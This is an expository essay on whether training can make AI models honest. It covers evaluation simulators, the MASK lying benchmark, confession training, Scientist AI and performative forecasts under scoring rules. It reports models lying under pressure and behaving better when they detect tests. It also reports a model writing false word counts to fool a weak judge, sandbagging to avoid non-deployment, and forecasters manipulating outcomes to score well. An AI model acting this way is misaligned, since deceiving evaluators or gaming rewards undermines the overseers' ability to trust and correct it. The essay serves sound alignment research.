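Developers don't need the theorem to reward honesty, though, because a binary reward from a perfect grader already favours the agent's best guess. With an imperfect grader, the best guess about the truth can differ from the best guess about the verdict. With the grader that passes 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a model with a credence of 0.4 in a claim should assign a probability of 0.56 to the claim passing. If the model can only answer "true" or "false", its expected reward is therefore higher for "true", even though its credence is below 0.5. The same happens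 at any credence between about 0.31 and 0.5.

Friedl and colleagues call a mistake "learnable" when the two best guesses differ in this way, given what the agent can observe. They show in Theorem 5.1 that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent is dishonest, because the answer that earns the most reward is the one the evaluator would give. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator. They contrast these mistakes with noisy ones, which nobody can predict and which may leave the incentive for honesty intact. In the example, whether the incentive survives depends on the kind of noise. A grader that errs at random, but passes falsehoods more often than it fails truths, still makes learnable mistakes by the paper's definition. One that errs equally often in both directions, and is right more often than not, leaves the best guess unchanged.

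### Why perfect feedback may not be enough

Suppose developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using only code simple enough for an expert engineer to label without mistakes. The model could learn to say whether the code is correct, or it could learn to say what the engineer would say. Throughout training, the two policies give the same answers and earn the same rewards.

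The two policies differ when the code contains a bug that the engineer would probably miss. Suppose the model is 90% sure that a program has such a bug, and the engineer would miss it 95% of the time but would always approve working code. Under the first policy, the model reports a 10% chance that the code is correct. Under the second, it reports about 96%, the probability that the engineer would approve the code.

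Strictly proper scoring doesn't remove this ambiguity. The two policies state the same confidence on every training example and differ only on cases that nobody scores, so any scoring rule gives them the same penalty. Friedl and colleagues point out a related difference from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies auctions and similar schemes. An auctioneer hands over the object to the winner, so bidders have a reason to reveal what it is worth to them. A deployed chatbot usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so its developers have to rely on the dispositions it acquired while they were still scoring it.

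Theorem 5.2 formalizes the problem for an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside it. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are fully capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes. Both make the same policies optimal in training, so the evaluation simulator, which has the second goal, also counts as fully capable there.

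### How strong are the theorem's assumptions?

The theorem's conclusion follows mostly from the assumption of indifference. The paper defines a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem adds only that the simulator is among the capable agents, and doesn't give the probability that training will produce one. The conclusion would hold whether a method produced a simulator in one run in a million or in half of its runs.

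Real training methods probably favour some capable agents over others, but it is hard to tell which. An honest model needs to understand code, while one that simulates the engineer must also know which bugs the engineer overlooks, so a preference for simpler solutions might favour honesty. But developers usually start from a model pretrained to predict human text, which has already learned a lot about what people would say, so learning to simulate the engineer may be a smaller change than learning to report honestly.

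The paper's abstract describes the result as an impossibility for any method that relies on feedback and the agent's behaviour alone, which is broader than what Theorem 5.2 proves. A method could use only behaviour and still not be indifferent, for example if its algorithm reliably finds the simplest policy that fits the data. The argument does establish that the feedback itself can't favour honesty over simulation when both lead to the same behaviour in training.

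Developers can reduce the ambiguity by adding cases where they know the truth and the engineer would get it wrong. They could insert subtle bugs into working programs and reward the model for finding them, so that a model that simulated the engineer would lose reward. The model might instead learn to report only the kinds of bug that developers know how to insert. It would then fail to report kinds that nobody had thought of, though this gap is much smaller than the original one.

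Another option, which Friedl and colleagues suggest, is to use interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) to provide feedback that doesn't depend on behaviour. This requires a method that can distinguish what the model takes to be true from what it expects people to say. A method's accuracy on settled facts can't show that it makes this distinction.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

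Developers have presented many tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020 (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a task that a false statement would help it complete. Separately, the researchers ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms and, for yes-or-no propositions, ask two more questions about related details.

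If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A second language model identifies which version of the proposition each reply asserts, and a program compares the results. A reply under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies, nor do replies where the model has no consistent belief. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate measure of accuracy.

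Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lying rates for ten of them. These ranged from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Highly capable models tended to be accurate on over 70% of the neutral questions, but no model in the comparison gave an explicitly honest answer under pressure in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

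The second correlation probably exaggerates how much less honest larger models are, because larger models had consistent beliefs more often and so had more opportunities to lie. Suppose two models each lie in 40% of the cases where they have a consistent belief. If the smaller one has such a belief in 50% of the examples and the larger one in 90%, their overall lying rates are 20% and 36%. The evidence that greater accuracy doesn't make models more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that scale makes them lie more.

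Some contradictions may also not be lies. Lying requires an intent to mislead, which the researchers tried to build into the examples but didn't check for in the replies. A model that writes a misleading press statement on request might be closer to a ghostwriter than to a liar, although the statement could still deceive readers. In one test, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier reply had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had either lied or been honest.

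Newer models often do much better. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) counts only cases where the evaluators could identify what the model knew. On this measure, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3% for honesty, while Code World Model, a programming model, and others in the comparison scored about 45%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results, reports MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the counting methods differ, these figures are only loosely comparable with those from 2025, but they show that making models more capable does not inevitably make them lie under this kind of pressure.

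Changing a model's internal activity can also help make it honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three ways of pushing the activity of Llama-3.3-70B in a direction associated with honesty. The three methods raised its MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with smaller gains on the examples about statistics. This is some evidence for Friedl and colleagues' suggestion that developers should not rely on behaviour alone, although steering a finished model is different from training one to be honest.

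A model could get a perfect MASK score and still be an evaluation simulator. A model that says what most people believe, both when asked neutrally and under pressure, gives matching answers and so counts as honest. So does a model that tells the same lie in both settings. MASK also records a belief as a single answer, so a model that is 60% sure but claims certainty passes as long as it gives the same answer each time.

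A test in one setting doesn't show how a model behaves in another. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a game in which one player secretly works against the rest. It found no significant link between the models' scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and how often they won in that role. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and bluffing within the rules of a game isn't dishonest in the usual sense.

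A more serious worry is that models may recognise tests and behave differently in them. When Anthropic examined internal activity during its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't show how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative, but they illustrate the same ambiguity as the code example, because a model that is always honest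 and one that is honest whenever it detects a test would get the same score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI has proposed leaving the reward for the main answer as it is and asking the model for a second output, a "confession", that is rewarded only for honesty. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and mentions any uncertainties or conflicts. Admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn more by admitting it.

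The confession also needs a judge, and judges make mistakes. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty can still be the best policy. In their example, a model facing a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it does best to cheat. Even if denying that it cheated would fool the confession judge 50% of the time, the model does better to confess if the judge would accept an honest confession more than 50% of the time. The judge probably would, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for hidden ones.

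In one experiment, researchers trained a model against a deliberately weak judge, which graded both its answers and its confessions, where the model reported whether it had met the task's requirements. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures as training went on. Even so, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. In one case, the model labelled its sentences with false word counts and then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

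On other tests, training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since even before training it rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. When it had behaved badly, it became more likely to say outright that the behaviour had made it fail an objective. The main exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the reason, which was to avoid a threat that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored too well. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, but the confessions omit the motive, which a developer would most want to know.

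The argument assumes that a judge can verify an honest confession more easily than it can expose a false denial. Suppose a judge who isn't told about a fault finds it only 20% of the time, so a denial succeeds 80% of the time. A model that copied a test's expected output can show the line of code, and the judge might accept its confession 95% of the time. A model that merely suspects its summary left out an important study has much less evidence to show. If the judge would accept that confession only 60% of the time, a denial would be rewarded more often.

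The code-correctness problem also applies to the confession judge. If training included only faults the judge could confirm, a model that confesses everything it knows would earn the same reward as one that confesses only what the judge could confirm. Training on many ordinary tasks would reduce this problem, and the method suits this because the judge doesn't need an answer key. But Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer the questions in a confession honestly without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

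Models were also less likely to confess when they had failed through confusion than when they had misbehaved on purpose. A confused model that reports success may be honest, because it believes what it says. This is a reason to also ask for the probability that the answer met each requirement. A developer could then apply a Brier score to these probabilities wherever a reliable check exists.

### A predictor with nothing to gain

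Scientist AI, a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio, tries instead to remove the model's incentives to misreport. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system that only assigns probabilities to statements. The training never rewards the system for what happens after someone uses its answers.

The first step, called contextualisation, changes the training data. If an author wrote that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, Scientist AI's training data would record that this author made the claim at a particular time, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, computational results and proven statements enter the data as facts.

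The second step treats the truth of each claim as a possible explanation of why people made it. Whenever someone in the data asserts X, a component called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the latent (hidden) variables that might explain the assertion. It can also propose others, such as "the author copied an encyclopedia". If 70% of writers say that the Wall is visible, the predictor can give a probability of 0.7 that the next writer will say so and a probability near zero that the Wall is visible.

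Bengio and colleagues give four reasons why this should favour accuracy and honesty:

1. Contextualisation gives the predictor a well-defined target, the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given the data and a starting set of probabilities (the prior).
2. Treating the truth of claims as a latent variable rewards the predictor for finding facts that explain many sources at once, instead of imitating each source.
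3. With enough computation, its probabilities approach the posterior.
4. Cases where it is highly confident and the posterior is not become vanishingly rare.

The training objective is lowest when the predictor matches the posterior, so it works like a strictly proper score, but for a whole set of probabilities rather than a single report. The posterior also fits the norms of epistemic utility theory, because it obeys the laws of probability and comes from conditionalizing on the data. But the arguments for conditionalization take the earlier credences as given, so they can't justify the choice of prior. Bengio and colleagues want a broad prior that favours shorter explanations, and they accept that a bad prior would make the posterior wrong.

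They use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. By that standard, even a mistaken predictor is honest if its answers depend on the evidence and not on the effects of giving them. This differs from saying what one believes, because it compares the answers with the posterior instead of with any state inside the model.

One objection they consider is that some sentences have no clear truth value. They reply that the data need only record that someone said "Red is the best color", which is a plain fact about the speaker. A second objection is that most text outside mathematics and the formal sciences consists of claims rather than verified facts, so the predictor may never learn what it means for such a claim to be true. They answer that the predictor gets practice whenever it uses the truth of a claim to explain why someone made it. They also assume that the predictor will usually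 favor true explanations because these account for more of the data, and that the distinction between a claim and a fact will carry over to new subjects. They acknowledge that experiments would have to confirm both assumptions.

A further objection is that a capable predictor might learn to influence the world to make its predictions come true. They reply that training uses a fixed set of data, and that developers are not allowed to choose between versions of the predictor based on how well each did after deployment. A dangerous predictor could still arise by chance, but they prove that the probability is at most $C \times R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, and $C$ limits how much training can raise that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that $R$ should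 be tiny because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that $C$ should be small because training never rewards those errors. They don't have measured values for either.

Bengio and colleagues also discuss whether the predictor's answers would match what it internally represents. The Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and training penalises reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent, which together would make a false rationale harder to maintain. But they concede that the predictor might represent things it can't put into words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

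Friedl and colleagues say that their results also cover systems of this kind, which have no goals in the world. The difficulty is that the predictor could learn to treat "X is true" as meaning "well-informed people would say X", which fits much of the data. Measurements that contradict expert opinion, such as a thermometer reading that showed the experts were wrong, are evidence against this interpretation. On questions where the data contain only testimony, such as what someone privately intended, it may fit as well as the literal interpretation.

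Nobody has yet shown how a full system would handle such questions. The 2026 paper sets out what contextualisation must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm, and the design rules out starting from an existing language model. As an intermediate experiment, the paper suggests fine-tuning a pretrained model on contextualised data. Researchers could then ask the model about popular misconceptions in subjects where they had withheld every direct measurement, and see whether it reports the truth or the consensus.

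## What happens when a report changes the fact it reports?

The accuracy argument for coherence assumes that a person's beliefs don't help determine which world she is in. Dominance arguments about action need the same assumption about acts. For example, a student would enjoy the week more without studying whether she goes on to pass her exam or fail it, but this doesn't show that she shouldn't study, because not studying makes her more likely to fail.

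Hilary Greaves, Michael Caie and Catrin Campbell-Moore have each described cases where beliefs change the facts they are about. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called Thwarted Accuracy, a mind reader controls whether X is true. If a person's credences are exactly 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, the mind reader makes X true. For any other credences, he makes X false if the person's credence in X is above 0.5, and true otherwise.

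| Credences in X and not-X | Brier penalty if X is true | Brier penalty if X is false | Penalty she would actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1 | 0.050 | 1.450 | 0.050 |
| 0.85, 0.15 | 0.045 | 1.445 | 1.445 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate the incoherent pair, but adopting them makes X false. No coherent credences would give her a penalty below 0.50.

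Joyce and Pettigrew respond by restricting the dominance argument to cases where beliefs don't affect the facts. In other cases they would judge credences by the effects of adopting them, and they accept that 0.8 and 0.1 are the only credences that are not irrational here. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein keep the dominance argument because they think different rules apply to beliefs and actions. Caie and Selim Berker give up the argument. The restriction makes no difference to a developer on questions about birthdays or capital cities, but it matters for forecasts that people read and act on.

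### One false belief for ten accurate ones

In Greaves's best-known case, an agent can lower her expected total inaccuracy by adopting one false belief. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with a chance of $1 - 0.5y$, where $y$ is her credence that the first child is there. If Emily is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her expected Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she becomes certain that the first child is not there, all ten come out, she can be certain of that too, and her only penalty is 1 point for the false belief. Joyce and Weatherson note that, of Greaves's five cases, only this one causes trouble for every form of consequentialism she discusses.

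Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate the expected penalty for any $y$:

$$(1-y)^2 + 10\cdot\frac{y}{2}\Big(1-\frac{y}{2}\Big) = 1 + 3y - 1.5y^2.$$

The expected penalty is lowest at $y = 0$. Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the temptation. The log score gives outright denial an infinite penalty, but a credence of 1% in the visible child would still reduce Emily's expected log penalty from 6.93 to 4.92.

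Konek and Levinstein reply that we must judge the act of adopting a belief separately from the belief itself. An act is good if it has good effects, so someone who wanted only accuracy would do well to take the bribe, just as she might do well to build a particle collider. A belief is good if it fits the world as it is. After Emily takes the bribe, she still has conclusive evidence that the child is in front of her. She should therefore think her credences would be more accurate if she raised her credence that the child is there to 1 and kept her credences about the other ten the same. On this account, credences are irrational if the person holding them should prefer different ones while the world stays fixed.

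The account also covers cases where a belief affects its own truth. Suppose a man's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his confidence that he will succeed. Any credence is then rational, because it matches the chance it produces. If an employee's chance of promotion is instead one minus her credence that she will be promoted, only a credence of 0.5 is rational. And if her boss promotes her if and only if her credence is below 0.5, no credence is rational. Konek and Levinstein accept that no credence is rational in some situations. Thwarted Accuracy seems to be another of these, since someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.1 who knows how the mind reader works can infer that X is true, and should prefer to be certain of it.

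### Carr's dilemma

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, doubts that the pursuit of accuracy can justify verdicts like these. In Carr's main example, a yoga student learns that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her confidence that she can do it. The usual rules of decision theory evaluate each credence by what would happen if she adopted it. A credence of 0.5 would get a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether she succeeded or failed, while a credence of 1 or 0 would get no penalty, so these rules require her to be certain of success or certain of failure. Carr finds this implausible because the student's information doesn't favour success over failure, and it would be strange if it supported complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

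The rules that epistemic utility theorists actually use allow her to stay at 0.5, because they also score credences in worlds where she doesn't hold them. Calculated from a credence of 0.5, certainty of success has an expected penalty of 0.5, since the calculation includes worlds where the handstand fails. But the student knows that if she were certain, she would succeed and her penalty would be zero, so 0.5 isn't the penalty she expects to get from being certain.

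Epistemic utility theorists face a dilemma. The usual decision rules are easy to understand as ways of pursuing accuracy, but they permit Emily's bribe and sometimes recommend incoherence. The other rules preserve coherence and conditionalization, but following them can leave a person less accurate than she knows she could have been. Carr prefers the second set of rules and concludes that they need a justification other than the aim of accuracy.

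Konek and Levinstein compare the problem to choosing a present. A man could ensure his partner gets what she wants by buying her socks and giving her a pill that makes her want socks, but a good present fits the desires she already has. They say good credences likewise fit the world instead of making the world fit them. This describes the kind of accuracy they value, but it doesn't give someone who simply wants to be accurate a reason to care how she achieves it, so Carr's challenge seems to stand.

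A developer can give a different reason for wanting reports that fit the world. People act on a forecast after hearing it, so they need it to be correct once it has been announced.

### A forecast that affects its own accuracy

Suppose a language model publishes the probability that a town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. A higher figure sends more drivers to fill their tanks, so if the model announces $q$, the chance of a shortage becomes

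$$f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q.$$

The only report that matches the chance it produces is 0.4, because $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The expected Brier penalty for announcing $q$ is

$$q^2 - 2q\,f(q) + f(q) \;=\; q^2 - 0.4q - q^2 + 0.2 + 0.5q \;=\; 0.2 + 0.1q.$$

The penalty is lowest at $q = 0$, so the model scores best by reporting that a shortage is impossible, even though the chance of one will then be 20%.

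| Announced | Resulting chance | Penalty for misreporting, $(q-f)^2$ | Penalty from uncertainty, $f(1-f)$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

An ordinary forecaster can't reduce the penalty from uncertainty, but this model can, by making the outcome more predictable. The penalty for misreporting grows with the square of the error, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to the change in the report, so for small misreports the gain can exceed the penalty. The model can therefore improve its score by being somewhat dishonest, unless the honest report is exactly 50%, where a small change in the chance has almost no effect on uncertainty.

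### How dishonest is the best-scoring report?

Researchers call forecasts that influence outcomes performative. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen given that she has made it. Konek and Levinstein require this kind of stability of beliefs. The analysis assumes that the forecaster knows how each possible forecast would affect the outcome. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast is honest and a different one scores better. If thelone effect of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and is picked at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0.

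With two outcomes, calculus gives the size of the gap. Let $\varphi(q)$ again be minus the expected penalty of someone who has credence $q$ and reports it. Unless the best-scoring report is 0 or 1, it satisfies

$$q - f(q) = f'(q)\,\frac{\varphi'(q)}{\varphi''(q)}.$$

The slope $f'(q)$ measures how strongly the forecast influences the chance, and the fraction depends only on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, the fraction is $q - \tfrac12$. If one extra percentage point in the forecast changes the chance by at most a tenth of a point, the best-scoring report is at most 5 points away from the resulting chance. The forecast has more influence in the petrol example, so the limit there is 25 points, and the actual gap is 20. Under the log score, the model in that example scores best by announcing about 18%, which makes the chance 29%.

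A developer can shrink the gap by choosing a rule that makes the fraction small. If $\varphi'(q) = e^{50q}$, the fraction is 1/50 everywhere, and the best petrol forecast is 42%, which results in a chance of 41%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that exponential rules like this one can make the gap as small as a developer likes if there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules make the stakes very uneven. In Schervish's terms, the rule above gives a decision threshold of 60% about 22,000 times as much weight as one of 40%, so a model trained with it might forecast badly at low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has very uneven stakes, even within the middling probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

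They also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes, with 948 randomly generated ways for the forecast to influence them. On average, the forecast with the best Brier score was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is the distance produced by moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These were toy models in which forecasts often had a strong influence, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

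Even a perfectly honest model may have several honest forecasts to choose from. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published. The exponential rule above would lead the model to choose the forecast near 90%, which makes a run very likely. The mirror image of that rule would lead it to choose the one near 10%. A developer who picks one of these rules therefore also picks which outcome the model will promote.

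### Can audits make the forecast honest?

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that fines misreports and is more likely to catch larger ones. In one of Chan's two models, the chance moves from its original value towards the forecast, as in the petrol example. However large the fine, no strictly proper rule then makes the original probability the best report, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. This is because the expected fine, like the Brier penalty for misreporting, is negligible for very small lies. If the expected fine is $\tfrac{k}{2}(q-0.4)^2$, the best petrol forecast is $0.4 - 0.1/k$ whenever that is above zero, which gives 30% at $k = 1$ and 39% at $k = 10$.

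Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee regardless of the outcome, so that only the fine depends on the forecast. The forecaster then does best to report the original probability. But an audit can measure the distance from that probability only if someone else can work it out, in which case the forecast may not be needed. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

The original probability isn't always the right target either. In Chan's other model, a very confident forecast pushes the chance back towards 50%, for example because supporters of a candidate who looks sure to win don't bother to vote. If the candidate's original chance is 90%, announcing 90% reduces it to about 64%. Announcing about 78% would make the chance about 78%, so an auditor who fined every departure from 90% would punish the more useful answer.

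### What the training method rewards

Whether a model learns to exploit its influence depends on how developers train it as well as on the scoring rule. Suppose the petrol model announces a forecast every week, and developers correct it using each week's outcome as if the forecast had not affected it. When the model forecasts 80%, shortages occur 60% of the time, so they retrain it to forecast 60%. The chance of a shortage then falls to 50%, the next forecast is 50%, and later forecasts approach 40%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining and gradient descent of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions.

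Reinforcement learning on the same weekly results could have the opposite effect. If the training program samples different announcements and reinforces those that go on to earn better scores, it will push the model towards 0%, because lower numbers score better. Both methods can use the same Brier score and outcomes, but only reinforcement learning gives the model credit for changing the outcome.

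Retraining has its own problems. If the chance is one minus the forecast, as with the insecure boss, complete retraining makes the forecast jump from 80% to 20% and back, although smaller steps would settle at 50%. In the bank example, a forecast that starts above 60% moves towards 90%, and one that starts below 60% moves towards 10%. This training doesn't reward the model for a bank run, but the model's initial forecast may determine whether one happens.

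Scoring each answer separately removes Emily's incentive to deny what she sees. If her answer about the child in front of her earns only its own Brier score, a denial loses her a point and gains her nothing. A developer can do the same by ensuring that the reward for one forecast never reinforces another. Separate scoring doesn't help with the petrol forecast, because that forecast affects its own outcome. It also doesn't help if one statement answers several questions at once, or if the model has learned to pursue a high total score.

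Past events are safer to train on because no forecast can change them, and Scientist AI takes advantage of this by using a fixed set of training data. But Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained entirely on historical data might still start to influence outcomes once it is in use and able to do so. Keeping the models with the best records after release could also favor those that influence outcomes, though Scientist AI's design rules out this kind of selection.

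Even a model without such a tendency can mislead people if its training data were collected before it published forecasts. If drivers react to no forecast as they would to a forecast of 0%, the petrol model will learn from past weekends that the chance is 20%. Once it publishes that figure, the chance rises to 30%.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke have proposed that an AI predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. A developer could keep a random selection of forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, and score only those. The model would then have no incentive to influence readers, but its best petrol forecast would again be 20%. That forecast is an honest answer about what would happen if nobody read it, so readers would have to work out for themselves how reading it changes the outcome. The method also fails if sealed forecasts leak, or if published forecasts from other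 copies of the model affect the same event.

### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. Each answer then takes the response as given, so the forecast can't affect the outcome by changing the response. But it can still affect which response people choose. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, which Hudson uses, one option has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. If a model reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first option, and the model's expected log penalty is 0.69. If it reports only a 20% chance for the first option, the decision-maker chooses the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.56. The decision-maker ends up with the worse option because its result is easier to predict.

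Hudson's remedy is to have at least two models make forecasts and to subtract from each model's penalty the average penalty of the others. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each option and picks the option with the best one. Suppose two models both claim that the first option has a 20% chance of success. They tie, but either could do better by honestly reporting 50%. The decision-maker would then choose the first option, and the honest model would beat its rival by 0.22 in expectation. A model also loses by exaggerating. If it claims a 60% chance for the second option, the decision-maker chooses that option, and a rival that honestly reports 25% wins by 0.25 in expectation. A model gains no advantage just from making the outcome easier to predict, because that helps both models equally.

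Hudson proves that whenever no model can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker picks the best option and every model has reported honestly about it. Among rules that treat all models, options and outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring has that property, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise here by accident. Models have much less incentive to be honest about options the decision-maker doesn't choose, because nobody finds out what would have happened. Choosing at random among several acceptable options can extend the incentive to all of those options.

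Competition also fixes the petrol forecast, at least on paper. Suppose two models announce $q_1$ and $q_2$, and drivers respond to the average. The first model's expected Brier penalty minus the second's is

$$(q_1 - q_2)\big(0.5(q_1+q_2) - 0.4\big).$$

If both models announce 0, the first can raise its score by 0.08 by switching to 0.4. If both announce 0.4, switching to any other forecast $q_1$ lowers the first model's score by $0.5(q_1-0.4)^2$. The honest forecast of 0.4 is now stable, although a single model would avoid it.

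This depends on the models acting separately. Two copies that always gave the same answer would always tie, honest or not, so the score would give them no joint reason to tell the truth. Hudson's training method avoids this problem by treating the rival's forecast as fixed when it updates a model.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let training reward the models for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the models became better at predicting the results of the chosen actions, but after an early improvement their forecasts across all actions became much less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. This happened faster when randomly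 switching off parts of the network made the two forecasts differ than when the forecasts were identical.

The theorem assumes that all the models have access to the true probabilities. Real models have different information and make different errors. A decision-maker who always believes the most favourable forecast may therefore choose an option only because one model has overestimated it. The simulation suggests that some disagreement does no harm, but both of its forecasts came from the same network.
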